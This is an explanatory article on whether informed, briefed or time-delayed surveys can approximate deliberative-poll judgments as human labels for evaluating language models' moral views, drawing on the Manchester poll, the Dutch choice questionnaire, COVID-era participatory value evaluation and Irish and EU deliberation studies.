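# Informed and time-delayed surveys as low-cost substitutes for deliberated moral judgment

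## Reflective moral judgment and how to test a cheap substitute

In an informed survey, people read facts or arguments before they give their view. In a time-delayed survey, they have to wait before answering, or they answer the same question again some days later. Both methods are meant to address a known weakness of ordinary polls, which is that people often answer within seconds on matters they have hardly thought about. Political scientists use a more thorough method called the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens spends a weekend reading, arguing and questioning experts before answering. A deliberative poll covers a few dozen questions at a time and requires accommodation for the participants. An informed or time-delayed survey needs only a web page, but how much of the deliberative poll's effect it can reproduce is an open question.

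The question matters for artificial intelligence because testing a language model's values requires human answers for comparison, often to hundreds or thousands of moral questions.

### Item labels and snap answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers score a model. In arithmetic, they score it against the correct answers, but moral questions have no agreed answer key. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) treat human judgment as the best available proxy for one. They also built a test that needs no new human answers. They add irrelevant details to a moral scenario and check whether a model still identifies the same morally relevant features. This measures consistency, but they rely on earlier comparisons with people for their assumption that models do well on the scenarios without the added details.

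An item label is the human answer, or distribution of answers, that researchers use as the reference for one benchmark question. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) took 500 short moral scenarios from an older dataset, had three annotators judge each one, and used the majority verdict as the label. The paper presents this label as a pragmatic comparison point, without claiming that it is the moral truth. Three leading commercial models matched it on 88 to 89% of items. Pairs of annotators agreed about 88% of the time, which implies that roughly 18% of items split two votes to one. On those items, the label would reverse if one annotator in the majority changed their mind.

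Other labels come from more people. For *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of 1,200 scenarios in which the respondent can comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate, seven crowdworkers judged each scenario. Researchers who use existing opinion surveys have thousands of respondents per question and can take either the average or the full spread of answers as the reference. The choice affects how a model scores. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) scored models both ways against the World Values Survey, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.47.

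Most such labels are snap answers, meaning answers to an ordinary question with no briefing, delay or prompt to reflect. Machidon and colleagues, however, also required their annotators to state their grounds. The *GAIN* team inserted dummy scenarios to screen out inattentive workers, but this kind of check doesn't make the remaining workers think longer.

Snap answers may be unreliable as a reference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question two years apart, answered almost as if at random. He called such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency in the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm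 ratings, dropping the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues give the same warning about benchmarks.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then, on 200 occasions, secretly showed them the rejected reply as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people caught a third to a half, so moral views may be somewhat firmer than opinions about chatbot prose. None of this evidence comes from benchmark-style moral dilemmas or shows what people would answer if they thought harder.

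### Considered judgment and discussion

Philosophers have a standard account of what thinking harder should involve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls held that moral inquiry should start from considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. In practice, they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and stand to gain nothing from the outcome. Rawls also discarded judgments that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment is a reason to expect people to give it up during reflection, but not a reason to discard it beforehand.

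Considered judgments are the starting point for reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person goes back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising either, until they agree. The narrow version removes inconsistencies from the judgments the person began with. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this process. No survey puts its respondents through it, so surveys can at most collect considered judgments. These are still useful, because some philosophers now use survey data, or the public's verdicts on particular cases, in their own search for equilibrium.

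A person can carry out Rawls's method alone. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that this leaves out the essential part, having to answer other people. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, defend that view with a psychological theory that people reason best when they argue with others. They argue against the claim, which the philosopher Robert Goodin made prominent, that deliberation happens mostly inside one person's head.

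A cheap survey can meet Rawls's standard if respondents are well briefed, calm and disinterested, but it can't meet a standard that requires discussion, because they answer alone. Their answers might still match the ones discussion would have produced, and researchers can measure whether they do by using the numerical results of deliberative polls.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin conceived the method in 1988, and according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run it more than 150 times. The first took place in Manchester in April 1994, on what Britain should do about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, describe the procedure:

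1. Interviewers questioned a national random sample of 869 people about crime policy.
2. They invited everyone to a weekend in Manchester, with expenses and £50. The 301 who came closely resembled those who stayed at home, apart from knowing somewhat more about law and politics.
3. The participants received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
4. In Manchester they split at random into small groups with trained moderators, and spent five and a half hours there in all.
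5. They put the groups' questions to balanced panels of experts for three hours, and to members of parliament from the three main parties for two.
6. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire as at the start.

The answer at the last step is the deliberated answer. Average opinion moved by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 items. Support for sending more offenders to prison, for instance, fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale.

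The Stanford laboratory presents such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the Manchester figures, because the poll had no randomly assigned control group and the shifts include the effect of anything else that happened between the two questionnaires. The shifts also combine the effects of reading and talking. Luskin and colleagues point out that many participants began following the news and discussing crime with their families weeks before they arrived. In later polls, researchers often interviewed a separate sample at the same time as the participants' last questionnaire, which controls for outside events but does not separate the effects of reading from those of talking.

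### The cheap designs and the recovered share

Each cheap design keeps a piece of the weekend and drops the rest.

- With a briefing, respondents read a page or more of facts or arguments and then answer.
- With a forced delay, they see the question but cannot answer until a set time has passed, usually seconds or minutes.
- With a request for reasons, they have to write down why they hold a view.
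- With a multi-day wait, they answer once, go about their lives, and answer again.
- With a conversation, they discuss the question with a language model, which can reply to objections but is not a fellow citizen with a different life.

To compare these designs with full deliberation, one needs a common measure. The recovered share is this reference's own yardstick and not an established statistic:

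recovered share = (cheap answer − snap answer) / (deliberated answer − snap answer)

Each answer is a group average on the same question and scale. Researchers should subtract from both differences the change in a control group of similar people who answer twice with nothing in between. A share of 1 means that the cheap design moved opinion exactly as far as deliberation did. A share above 1 means it moved opinion further, and a share below 0 means it moved opinion in the opposite direction.

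In an invented example, respondents rate the statement "A charity may exaggerate one child's story if this brings in more donations" from 0 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable). The average snap answer is 6.2. The average is 5.4 after a briefing and 4.0 after a weekend of deliberation, while a control group drifts from 6.2 to 6.0 over the same period. The briefing therefore produces −0.8 / −2.2, or 36%, of the shift seen after deliberation. Subtracting the control group's drift of −0.2 from both shifts gives −0.6 / −2.0, or 30%.

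### When deliberation barely moves opinion

The ratio is stable in that example because its denominator is large. In Manchester, average agreement that death is the right penalty for some crimes went from 3.80 to 3.79 after deliberation. If a briefing had changed the average by a trivial 0.05, the recovered share would have been 5 for a decrease and −5 for an increase. If deliberation does not change the average at all, the ratio is undefined.

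The same problem arises in medicine with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements used in place of slow outcomes, such as tumour growth in place of survival. One statistic measures how much of a treatment's effect on the real outcome the surrogate captures. It is calculated differently from the recovered share but also divides by the full effect, so it is undefined when that effect is zero, as *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* adds that, as a rule of thumb, the statistic's margin of error stays wide unless the full effect exceeds four standard errors. Suppose 300 people deliberate and their individual changes on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error of the average change is then about 0.15, so by that rule the recovered share is unreliable for any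 item that deliberation moves by less than 0.6 points.

The average can also stay the same while many people change their answers. Only 58% of the Manchester participants gave the same answer on the death penalty both times. The rest changed their answers, some only through the noise that appears whenever people answer a question twice, and the changes cancelled out. The recovered share does not measure these individual changes, which matter if the item label is a distribution or if anyone wants to know who changed and why.

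A better approach is to fit a straight line through the origin to many items at once, with each item's deliberative shift *d* on the horizontal axis and its cheap shift *c* on the vertical axis. The slope is the sum of *c* × *d* over all items, divided by the sum of *d*². This equals the average of the items' recovered shares, weighted by the squares of their deliberative shifts. For example, suppose there is a second item besides the charity item, and deliberation moved opinion on it by 0.05 while the briefing moved it by 0.10. Its recovered share is 2, and the plain average of the two items' shares is a meaningless 1.15. The regression slope is 0.30, because the charity item has 1,600 times the weight.

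The scatter around the line is as informative as the slope. If the points lie close to a line with slope 0.3, a researcher could collect low-cost answers and use the line to estimate the deliberated ones. The same slope with widely scattered points would still describe the set as a whole, but it would be little help in estimating any single deliberated answer.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made this kind of comparison for policy questions in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans chat with language models for about ten minutes on average, and compared the average shifts in opinion on 65 policy proposals with those in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the chats too. This pattern did not appear among people who had chatted about travel, so merely using a chatbot does not explain it.

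Sampling noise in the deliberative shifts flattens the slope, which can make a cheap design look worse than it is. Hewitt and colleagues warn that noise probably makes their own association look too weak. The opposite error arises if a researcher subtracts the same average snap judgment from both the cheap and the deliberated answers. Any chance error in that average then pushes both shifts the same way, making the two methods appear to agree more than they do. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate baseline group for each method.

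A good fit in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example from advanced colorectal cancer. Across ten early trials, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found 46%, and the article suggests that the arrival of further treatments can weaken such a link. Deliberative polls have mostly dealt with public policy, and a line fitted to tax and climate proposals might not hold for lying, promises or sacrificial dilemmas, which are about whether one person may be harmed to save several others. Finding out would require deliberation on some moral items.

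### Direction, size and final position

A claim that a cheap survey "matches" deliberation can mean that it moves opinion in the same direction, moves it by the same amount, or brings it to the same final position. In the charity example, the briefing moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation, but by a different amount and to a different final position. The briefed average of 5.4 is on the permissive side of the midpoint and the deliberated average of 4.0 is on the other side. This is the most harmful kind of mismatch for a benchmark, because a label of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" based on the briefed average would be wrong.

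A low-cost design can match the direction and size of the shift that deliberation produces and still end at the wrong average. Suppose a panel of online volunteers starts at 7.5 on the charity item, because volunteers differ from a random sample, and a briefing lowers their average by the same 2.0 points as deliberation. They finish at 5.5 instead of the deliberated average. A design can also end at the right average without changing anyone's answers, because where deliberation leaves the average unchanged, snap answers already give the right one.

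When the goal is to label items, a substitute should be judged by how close its final answers are to the deliberated ones, because a label records people's final views, not how much those views changed. That distance should be compared with the distance between the snap and deliberated answers. A briefing that leaves the average 1.4 points from the deliberated answer has improved the label if the snap answer was 2.2 points away. Items that deliberation never moves cannot show any improvement. If the label is a distribution, its spread must also match that of the deliberated answers. The chats that Hewitt and colleagues studied slightly widened the spread of opinion on questions where the deliberative polls had narrowed it, so the distributions would have differed even if the averages had matched.

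### Better opinions and deliberated opinions

Many studies of low-cost designs have no deliberating group to compare with. They instead measure whether people repeat their answers later, whether the answers fit with each other, and how sure people feel. It is a bad sign when answers lack these properties. But a person who settles every question with the same slogan will score well on all three measures, and might still change their answers a good deal after an hour with people who disagree.

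In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Selecting annotators for consistency therefore makes the labels stricter. Nobody in the dataset deliberated, so it is unknown whether deliberation would also make them stricter. Annotators can also be consistent while answering a different question from the intended one. For example, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently rate informativeness instead of helpfulness.

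Confidence is also an unreliable guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can meet all of Rawls's conditions, feel sure, and still be badly mistaken. It also cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgments shifted with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Gains in stability or confidence are therefore weak evidence that a cheap survey has come closer to the deliberated answer. Direct evidence requires asking the same questions of people who did deliberate.

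## The choice questionnaire

The best-documented informed survey grew out of a Dutch dispute over nuclear power. In the early 1980s, opposition outside parliament was strong enough that the government organised a national debate on how the country should generate its electricity. It wanted to hear from ordinary citizens, but the people who attend public hearings, though they may know the subject, are mostly middle-aged and well educated. Opinion polls reach a fair cross-section of the public but record snap answers. Neijens, De Ridder and Saris (1992), in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, describe the questionnaire they built to get informed answers from a representative sample. They called it the choice questionnaire, and later users often call it the information-and-choice questionnaire. Almost all the evidence on it concerns public policy, chiefly energy.

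### The procedure

In this method, experts establish what each option would lead to, and respondents judge how good or bad that would be. In the Dutch debate, a steering committee with members from opposing camps consulted interested organisations and action groups, held public hearings on the controversial points and wrote an interim report. The researchers turned the report into short statements, and the committee made the final decisions on the text. The format comes from decision analysis, a theory that describes each option by its outcomes on several attributes, such as cost or pollution, and their likelihood.

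Respondents then went through five steps:

1. They received six options: fixed amounts of natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power and wind energy, and a conservation plan. They had to pick three. Any three would supply enough energy, so there were 20 possible combinations.
2. For each option they read a card with six to nine consequences. The gas card covered electricity prices, income for the treasury, shrinking reserves, climate change, air pollution and acid rain. Where experts disagreed, the card gave the competing views and explained the disagreement on the back.
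3. They marked each consequence as important or unimportant. If it was important, they called it an advantage or a disadvantage and gave it a number, with 400 standing for one that is neither great nor small. The number had to allow for how likely the consequence was.
4. They added up the advantages of each option, and separately its disadvantages.
5. With all six cards and their totals in view, they chose. Nobody told them to follow the totals.

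The ratings were meant to make people take in each statement instead of skimming the card, and the totals were provided so they did not have to remember dozens of judgments when they chose. An interviewer explained the task at the respondent's home, worked through an example, left the booklet and came back for it a week later. The design combines a briefing with a wait of up to several days, during which people could also talk to their families.

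Here is an invented example with two options. A hospital discovers that a patient received the wrong drug, which did no harm. Should the staff tell the patient? Two respondents, Anna and Bram, rate the consequences from −9 (extreme disadvantage) to +9 (extreme advantage). Later versions of the questionnaire used this scale.

| Option and consequence | Anna | Bram |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell the patient** | | |
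| The patient can ask for a check-up | +5 | +2 |
| The patient will worry for several weeks | −3 | −6 |
| The ward will handle drugs more carefully | +4 | +3 |
| *Advantages / disadvantages* | 9 / 3 | 5 / 6 |
| **Say nothing** | | |
| Staff can spend the time on other patients | +2 | +3 |
| The family avoids a dispute with the hospital | +1 | +2 |
| There is a small chance that the patient finds out and stops trusting doctors | −6 | −3 |
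| *Advantages / disadvantages* | 3 / 6 | 5 / 3 |

Anna's ratings total +6 for telling and −3 for silence. She chooses telling, so her choice agrees with her totals. Bram's ratings total −1 for telling and +2 for silence, but he also chooses telling, because he thinks patients are entitled to know what happened to them. His choice is inconsistent by the developers' measure, and a respondent who ticked a box at random could produce the same record.

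### How the choices compared with ratings and ordinary polls

In May 1983, interviewers took the questionnaire to 1,574 people. About 81% completed every task and 7% handed back a blank booklet. Those who finished were somewhat younger and better educated, but age and education explained only 5% of the variation in who took part.

Neijens and colleagues counted a choice as consistent if the three chosen options had the highest totals of advantages minus disadvantages. By this standard, 68% of the people who completed the questionnaire chose consistently. Someone picking at random would do so about 5% of the time.

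High agreement would mean little if people had simply rated everything about their favourite option highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. This would make the ratings on each card rise and fall together, but the average correlation between ratings on the same card was only 0.20. The strongest correlations were on the gas, oil and coal cards, which each listed several similar harms, such as air pollution and acid rain.

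To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, the researchers also measured consistency with some of the parts missing:

| What respondents had before choosing | Consistent choices |
|---|---|
| No information | 37% |
| The information as continuous text | 48% |
| The information, with a rating for each consequence | 57% |
| The information, ratings and totals | 68% |

Each addition raised consistency by about ten percentage points. Most people who had only read the briefing still chose a combination that did not match their own view of the consequences. That counts against informed surveys that show people a page of facts and then immediately ask the question.

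However, these figures probably overstate the benefit of the full procedure. People in the top two rows rated the consequences after choosing, while those in the bottom two rated them first. People who have just added up their ratings can pick the options with the highest totals to save effort or to look consistent, without having thought any harder about energy. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire*, which is the developers' own publicity, puts agreement at more than 70% with the ratings and only 30% with the information alone, twice the gap in the 1992 article.

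The questionnaire also produced different choices from an ordinary survey. Interviewers asked a separate sample to choose three options on the spot, with no briefing. They picked the familiar fuels, coal and oil, more often than the questionnaire's respondents did, and picked conservation, nuclear power and wind less often. The people in this sample then took home the same information, rated the consequences and chose again. This time 48% changed their answer, 40% by swapping one option and 8% by swapping two.

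Nobody answered twice without a briefing in between, so some of that 48% is noise. But noise alone would have largely cancelled out, whereas the overall distribution of choices shifted by a statistically significant amount.

Ten years later the Dutch government commissioned an updated version, again about electricity. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996) reports on 991 people who chose two options out of six, with a computer adding up their ratings. Only about half chose the permitted combination that their own ratings scored highest. Fewer people matched than in 1983, even though there were ten permitted combinations instead of 20, which made matching by luck easier. Matches were more common among people who were better educated or more involved in the issue.

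Two months later, the researchers asked 202 of these respondents to choose again, without the cards. On average, people replaced between 0.5 and slightly more than 1 of their two options, depending on their education. Some had presumably forgotten the information, but whatever the reason, people's choices don't necessarily last even when they have rated every consequence.

Agreement between choices and ratings tests coherence. None of these studies included a group that deliberated on the same question, so a recovered share can't be calculated from them, although researchers later compared the questionnaire with focus groups. Vlek, an early critic in the Netherlands, replied to the method's developers in *Keuze-enquête met informatiebeoordeling*. He argued that they had defended it with faulty arguments and overlooked relevant facts, and he called for experiments on its crucial assumptions.

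### The 1997 test

One such assumption is that people choose differently because of what they read. The 1983 comparisons could not establish this, because people who filled in the questionnaire had not only new information but also a visit from an interviewer, a week to think and dozens of ratings to make. Any of these might have changed their minds, since people can come to a new view just by thinking about a subject.

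van Knippenberg and Daamen and a colleague ran an experiment, published in 1997, that dealt with this problem. They gave respondents the choice questionnaire with different information, and the respondents made significantly different choices. The extra time and the rating task cannot explain a difference between people who all had both. The content of the briefing must have caused it.

This is good news for the method, because it means that respondents use the briefing rather than just repeat what they already thought. But it also means that whoever writes the briefing can change the result. In the hospital example, if the card said the patient's worry would last a day or two instead of several weeks, Bram might rate it −2 instead of −6. His total for telling would then rise from −1 to +3, ahead of silence at +2. The new total is an improvement if the shorter estimate is accurate, but if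 doctors disagree about how long such patients worry, the total depends on which doctor the researcher asked.

The experiment does not show how people used the information, either. Some may have weighed it carefully, while others may have gone along with whichever option the cards made look better, and both would produce a difference between the groups. An item's label therefore belongs to the question together with its briefing, and two research teams with different but reasonable briefings could publish different labels for the same moral scenario. The Dutch energy surveys used committees to guard against one-sided information. The steering committee did this in 1983, and in the later survey an independent committee had to approve the text before the researchers used it.

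### The 2005 referendum

In June 2005 the Netherlands voted on the proposed constitution for the European Union. According to Nijeboer's *The Dutch Referendum*, this was the country's first national referendum in modern history, and 61.5% voted against on a turnout of 63.3%. *Helping citizens decide in referendums* (2009) describes a trial of the choice questionnaire on a random sample of 340 people shortly before the vote. Many of them knew little about the constitution and had inconsistent preferences. The questionnaire made their voting preferences more consistent, especially among less politically sophisticated people.

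This extends the energy results to a real yes-or-no decision, which is closer to the format of many benchmark items than a choice among 20 energy plans. The structured briefing made a difference even in the middle of a campaign, when respondents could find arguments if they wanted them. But the researchers again measured consistency and did not compare responses with deliberated answers. The referendum result can't substitute for those answers, because most voters had only followed the campaign.

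### Participatory value evaluation

A more recent Dutch method, participatory value evaluation, keeps the briefing and the forced choice but drops the ratings. Participants take the role of a policymaker. They see several options with their expected effects and recommend a package that stays within a limit, such as a budget. Researchers then infer from thousands of these packages how much weight people gave to each effect, whereas respondents to the choice questionnaire have to state those weights themselves.

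Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, used the method during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They began designing the survey on 9 April 2020 and opened it on 29 April. By 4 May, 3,358 members of an online panel and 26,293 volunteers had advised the government on eight ways of relaxing the rules, such as allowing visits to nursing homes or reopening contact professions (those that involve working close to clients). For each option, participants saw the projected deaths among people under and over 70, lasting injuries, lost household income and the extra pressure on the health system. They could not choose a package that raised this pressure by more than 50%. The volunteers' packages raised it by 32% on average, compared with 28% for the panel's.

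The researchers deliberately varied the projections. Some participants read that reopening contact professions would lead to 200 additional deaths among people over 70, and others read 400, 600 or 1,000. This applies the idea of the 1997 experiment on a large scale, and makes it possible to measure how strongly each number affects people's choices. Leaving out personal characteristics and chance, the statistical model is

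appeal of an option = exp(δ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* is the size of one listed effect and each β is the weight people gave it. The term δ is the part of the option's appeal that the listed effects do not explain. The estimated weights imply that participants regarded preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as equal to preventing 168 among people over 70.

The same estimates show that people responded to the briefing's figures, but far more to what the option was. Raising the projected deaths among over-70s from 200 to 1,000 lowers an option's appeal by only about 4%. If all the listed effects were identical, reopening contact professions would have 4.6 times the appeal of lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, which had few infections. A team labelling moral items could vary its briefings in the same way to find out how much its labels depend on details that experts dispute.

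Later versions are easier to use. *Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of them, in which 28,000 people advised Dutch local, regional and national governments on sustainable energy. Participants moved a slider for each policy, and dials immediately showed the effects. The province of Gelderland also held a citizens' assembly, which made little use of the survey results. The study examines what citizens and officials wanted from participation. It does not compare the assembly's views with the survey's, which could have shown whether people who discuss energy policy together reach the same view as people who move sliders alone. Mouter and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars have criticised these surveys because participants cannot question an expert or one another.

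### Consequences, rights and duties

Both methods describe an option by its consequences. That suits energy policy, but many people believe some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. For example, they may think a doctor must not deceive a patient, however much worry the deception would prevent.

Adding up ratings cannot express the belief that no number of advantages can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. The coal card in the 1990s survey included a few deaths a year from mining and transport as well as the sight of ash heaps, and respondents rated both on the same scale from −9 to +9. Two advantages rated +5 each would therefore outweigh even the worst violation, which could be rated no lower than −9. The 1983 scale had no fixed maximum, so a respondent could have given a violation an enormous number, but enough advantages would still outweigh it.

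Another difficulty is that two acts can have the same consequences and still differ morally. Suppose the hospital staff could either say nothing about the wrong drug or falsely tell the patient that the treatment went as planned. If the patient never learns the truth, the two cards might be identical, though many people would consider the lie worse. Sacrificial dilemmas often depend on this kind of difference, because they vary how someone is harmed while keeping the number of deaths the same.

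In the lockdown survey, people raised such concerns without prompting. Mouter and colleagues counted the reasons that 600 participants wrote down. Of these participants, 113 objected that freeing the northern provinces from restrictions would undermine solidarity, and 70 objected that exempting people with immunity would split society. Special rules for the young were age discrimination according to 27, and 17 described deciding about family visits in a nursing home as a fundamental right. None of these concerns was among the effects listed in the survey. But practical doubts were at least as common. The northern plan seemed unenforceable to 122 people, and 121 distrusted the immunity tests. Principles therefore account for only part of what the statistical model leaves unexplained.

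The best defence of the choice questionnaire is that it leaves the final choice open. Bram can read the cards, add up his ratings and still decide that the patient has a right to know. Information about consequences is still useful to him, because most people who believe in duties also care about harm and would want to know whether the drug did any. The cards can also include considerations other than consequences, such as "The staff would be breaking the hospital's promise to be open about mistakes". Van Knippenberg and Daamen mention a comparison of informed opinion on euthanasia and doctor-assisted suicide in Michigan and the Netherlands, so researchers have at least applied the method to topics other than energy and traffic.

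This reply is convincing as long as researchers use the choice as the label, ignore the totals, and stop treating disagreement between the two as a sign of poor thinking. That would mean giving up the main measure by which the questionnaire's developers judged it. One remedy would be to add a box beside each statement, marked "this rules the option out, whatever its advantages", which would distinguish Bram from the respondent who ticked at random. Participatory value evaluation already uses similar fixed limits. In the national energy surveys that de Vries and colleagues describe, participants could not continue until their plan reached 100% sustainable energy. But the designers set that limit, and if they did the same on a moral question, they would decide the answer in advance.

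The procedure might also lead people to treat a moral question as arithmetic. Someone who has just rated six consequences and added them up may set aside an objection they would otherwise have raised. Consistent choices rose from 57% to 68% once respondents totalled their ratings, but this effect could explain the rise as well as better reasoning could. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same briefing on a set of moral dilemmas, have only half of them rate and total the consequences, and see whether that half more often approves of breaking a promise or harming one person to get a better result.

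## Briefing, private reflection and group deliberation compared

Several researchers have tried to find out which part of a deliberative event changes people's minds. An informed survey could produce nearly the same answers as a weekend of deliberation if reading and listening cause most of the change, but if discussion does, a briefing will leave people close to their snap answers. All the evidence comes from public policy questions, such as property taxes, immigration and a road through a rainforest, rather than sacrificial dilemmas or other invented moral cases.

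### Deliberation within

Goodin uses "deliberation within" to mean weighing reasons in one's own head, which includes imagining what other people would say. He thinks talking is useful mainly because it prompts this reflection. Everyone in a country of millions can reflect, even though they can't all join one discussion, so the theory suggests a way to get the benefits of deliberation on a large scale.

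The main evidence for it came from a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears witnesses and then discusses a public question. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) analysed a jury of 12 Australians who met in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through a rainforest beside a coral reef. In an information phase before their formal discussion, the jurors visited the road, received background briefings and questioned witnesses.

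Most of the change came in the information phase. Jurors who had feared for the reef became less worried about it, and those who had thought the road vital for tourism and remote towns became less concerned about that. Only one item moved by a similar amount during the discussion phase. Jurors became less inclined to think that any decision about the road would leave them personally worse off. Three quarters of them rated discussion as the least important reason for changing their minds.

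Landemore and Mercier doubt that the jury shows what Goodin and his co-author think it does. The jurors talked to one another throughout the information phase, over lunch and when they decided what to ask the witnesses. They also knew they would soon have to defend their views, which may have made them listen more carefully. The questionnaire called the first phase "information", which may have influenced how the jurors explained their changes of mind.

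Goodin and Niemeyer had anticipated the point about informal talk, arguing that the road had long been publicly controversial, so a little more chat could hardly have changed the jurors' minds. Landemore and Mercier answer that people have more reason to listen in a jury than in everyday life. Nobody recorded what the jurors said to each other in the first phase, so this case can't settle the dispute. The study also had no control group, and a site visit with live witnesses is a much richer experience than a page of facts in a survey.

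Landemore and Mercier have a theoretical reason to expect more from discussion than from private reflection. People are good at finding arguments for what they already believe and at spotting flaws in what others say. Someone thinking alone tends to do only the first. In a group whose members disagree, everyone argues for their own side and checks everyone else's arguments, so the group considers more arguments than any member would alone. Under this theory, people can still reason well in private, especially if they expect to have to defend their views. Niemeyer, who co-wrote the jury study, has since moved towards Landemore and Mercier's position. *How deliberation happens* endorses the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups.

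### Changes before the event

Two much larger events seemed to support the importance of briefing. In Denmark, 364 citizens took part in a deliberative poll on whether the country should adopt the euro (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007, *How deliberation makes better citizens*). Interviewers questioned them at recruitment and again three weeks later, after they had received the briefing. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, report that opinions changed more between those two interviews than over the weekend of deliberation. They also point out that the organisers varied how they administered the questionnaires and had no control group. Either a different type of interview or three weeks of news about the euro could have produced some of the change.

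The second event was Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll near Brussels in 2009 for 348 people from across the European Union. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, gives their average answers at recruitment in April, on arrival in late May and at the end. Dividing the change before arrival by the total change up to the end gives the last column:

| Scale from 0 to 10 | Recruitment | Arrival | End | Share of change before arrival |
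|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 53% |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 63% |
| Support for strong climate measures | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 54% |
| Seriousness of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 53% |

So more than half of the change took place before the participants met. The first row is weak evidence because the total change was only 0.17 points, but the other three rows are based on larger changes.

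These percentages aren't recovered shares, because the briefing materials participants received weren't the only possible influence on their views before they arrived. Participants also knew for weeks that they were going to a meeting about immigration and climate change, and they could follow the news and talk to family and friends, as many participants in the Manchester poll had done. Nobody interviewed the control group in May, but its support for strong climate measures rose by 0.24 points between April and August without any briefing. If the participants' views drifted by the same amount before they arrived, the share in the third row falls from 54% to 33%.

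### An information-only group in Ireland

In all three events, everyone who received the information also went on to deliberate. Researchers need an information-only group to find out how a briefing affects people who expect no discussion. O'Malley and colleagues had one in 2011, when a project called We the Citizens tried out a citizens' assembly in Ireland.

Interviewers telephoned 1,200 people. When they mentioned a specific weekend, fewer than 30% were willing to attend. The organisers invited 160 of those willing, and 100 came. They sat at tables of eight with a trained facilitator, heard short presentations by experts, asked them questions and talked. On Sunday morning they discussed whether Ireland should close its budget deficit by raising taxes or cutting spending.

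The researchers sent the same expert papers on this topic to people who had been interested in the weekend but could not come, and reinterviewed 101 of them. A control group answered the questions twice and received nothing. The table shows the percentage of each group who held a view before and after. The recovered share is calculated after subtracting the control group's change.

| View | Deliberators | Information-only group | Control group | Recovered share |
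|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58 → 40 | 53, no significant change | 59, no significant change | about 0 |
| Against selling state assets | 49 → 91 | 53 → 49 | 50 → 46 | 0 |
| For cutting spending | 66 → 74 | 61 → 66 | 63 → 68 | 0 |
| For water charges | 62 → 85 | no movement | 49 → 54 | about −0.3 |

On the property tax, deliberation moved opinion by 18 percentage points and the briefing had no detectable effect. The estimate of the briefing's effect is rough because the information-only group had only 101 members. If a quarter of them changed sides between the interviews, the group's overall shift could have been nearly ten points without reaching statistical significance. The briefing could therefore account for as much as half of the 18-point shift.

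The result for state assets is firmer. The information-only group and the control group both moved by −4 points, while the deliberators moved by +42. The share is therefore 0 / 46, and a ten-point error in the information-only group's change would alter it by only about 0.2. On the spending question, without the control group, the briefing would appear to have recovered 5 / 8, or 63%, of the effect of deliberation, but people who had received nothing also moved by five points. The negative share for water charges is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why a briefing would stop people from shifting along with everyone else.

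Because people chose whether to attend, self-selection may have enlarged the 46-point gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The deliberators' average interest in politics was 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.65 in the information-only group and 4.2 in the control group. People who give up a weekend may also be readier to change their minds. However, the groups started with similar views on most of the budget questions, and everyone in the information-only group had also wanted to attend.

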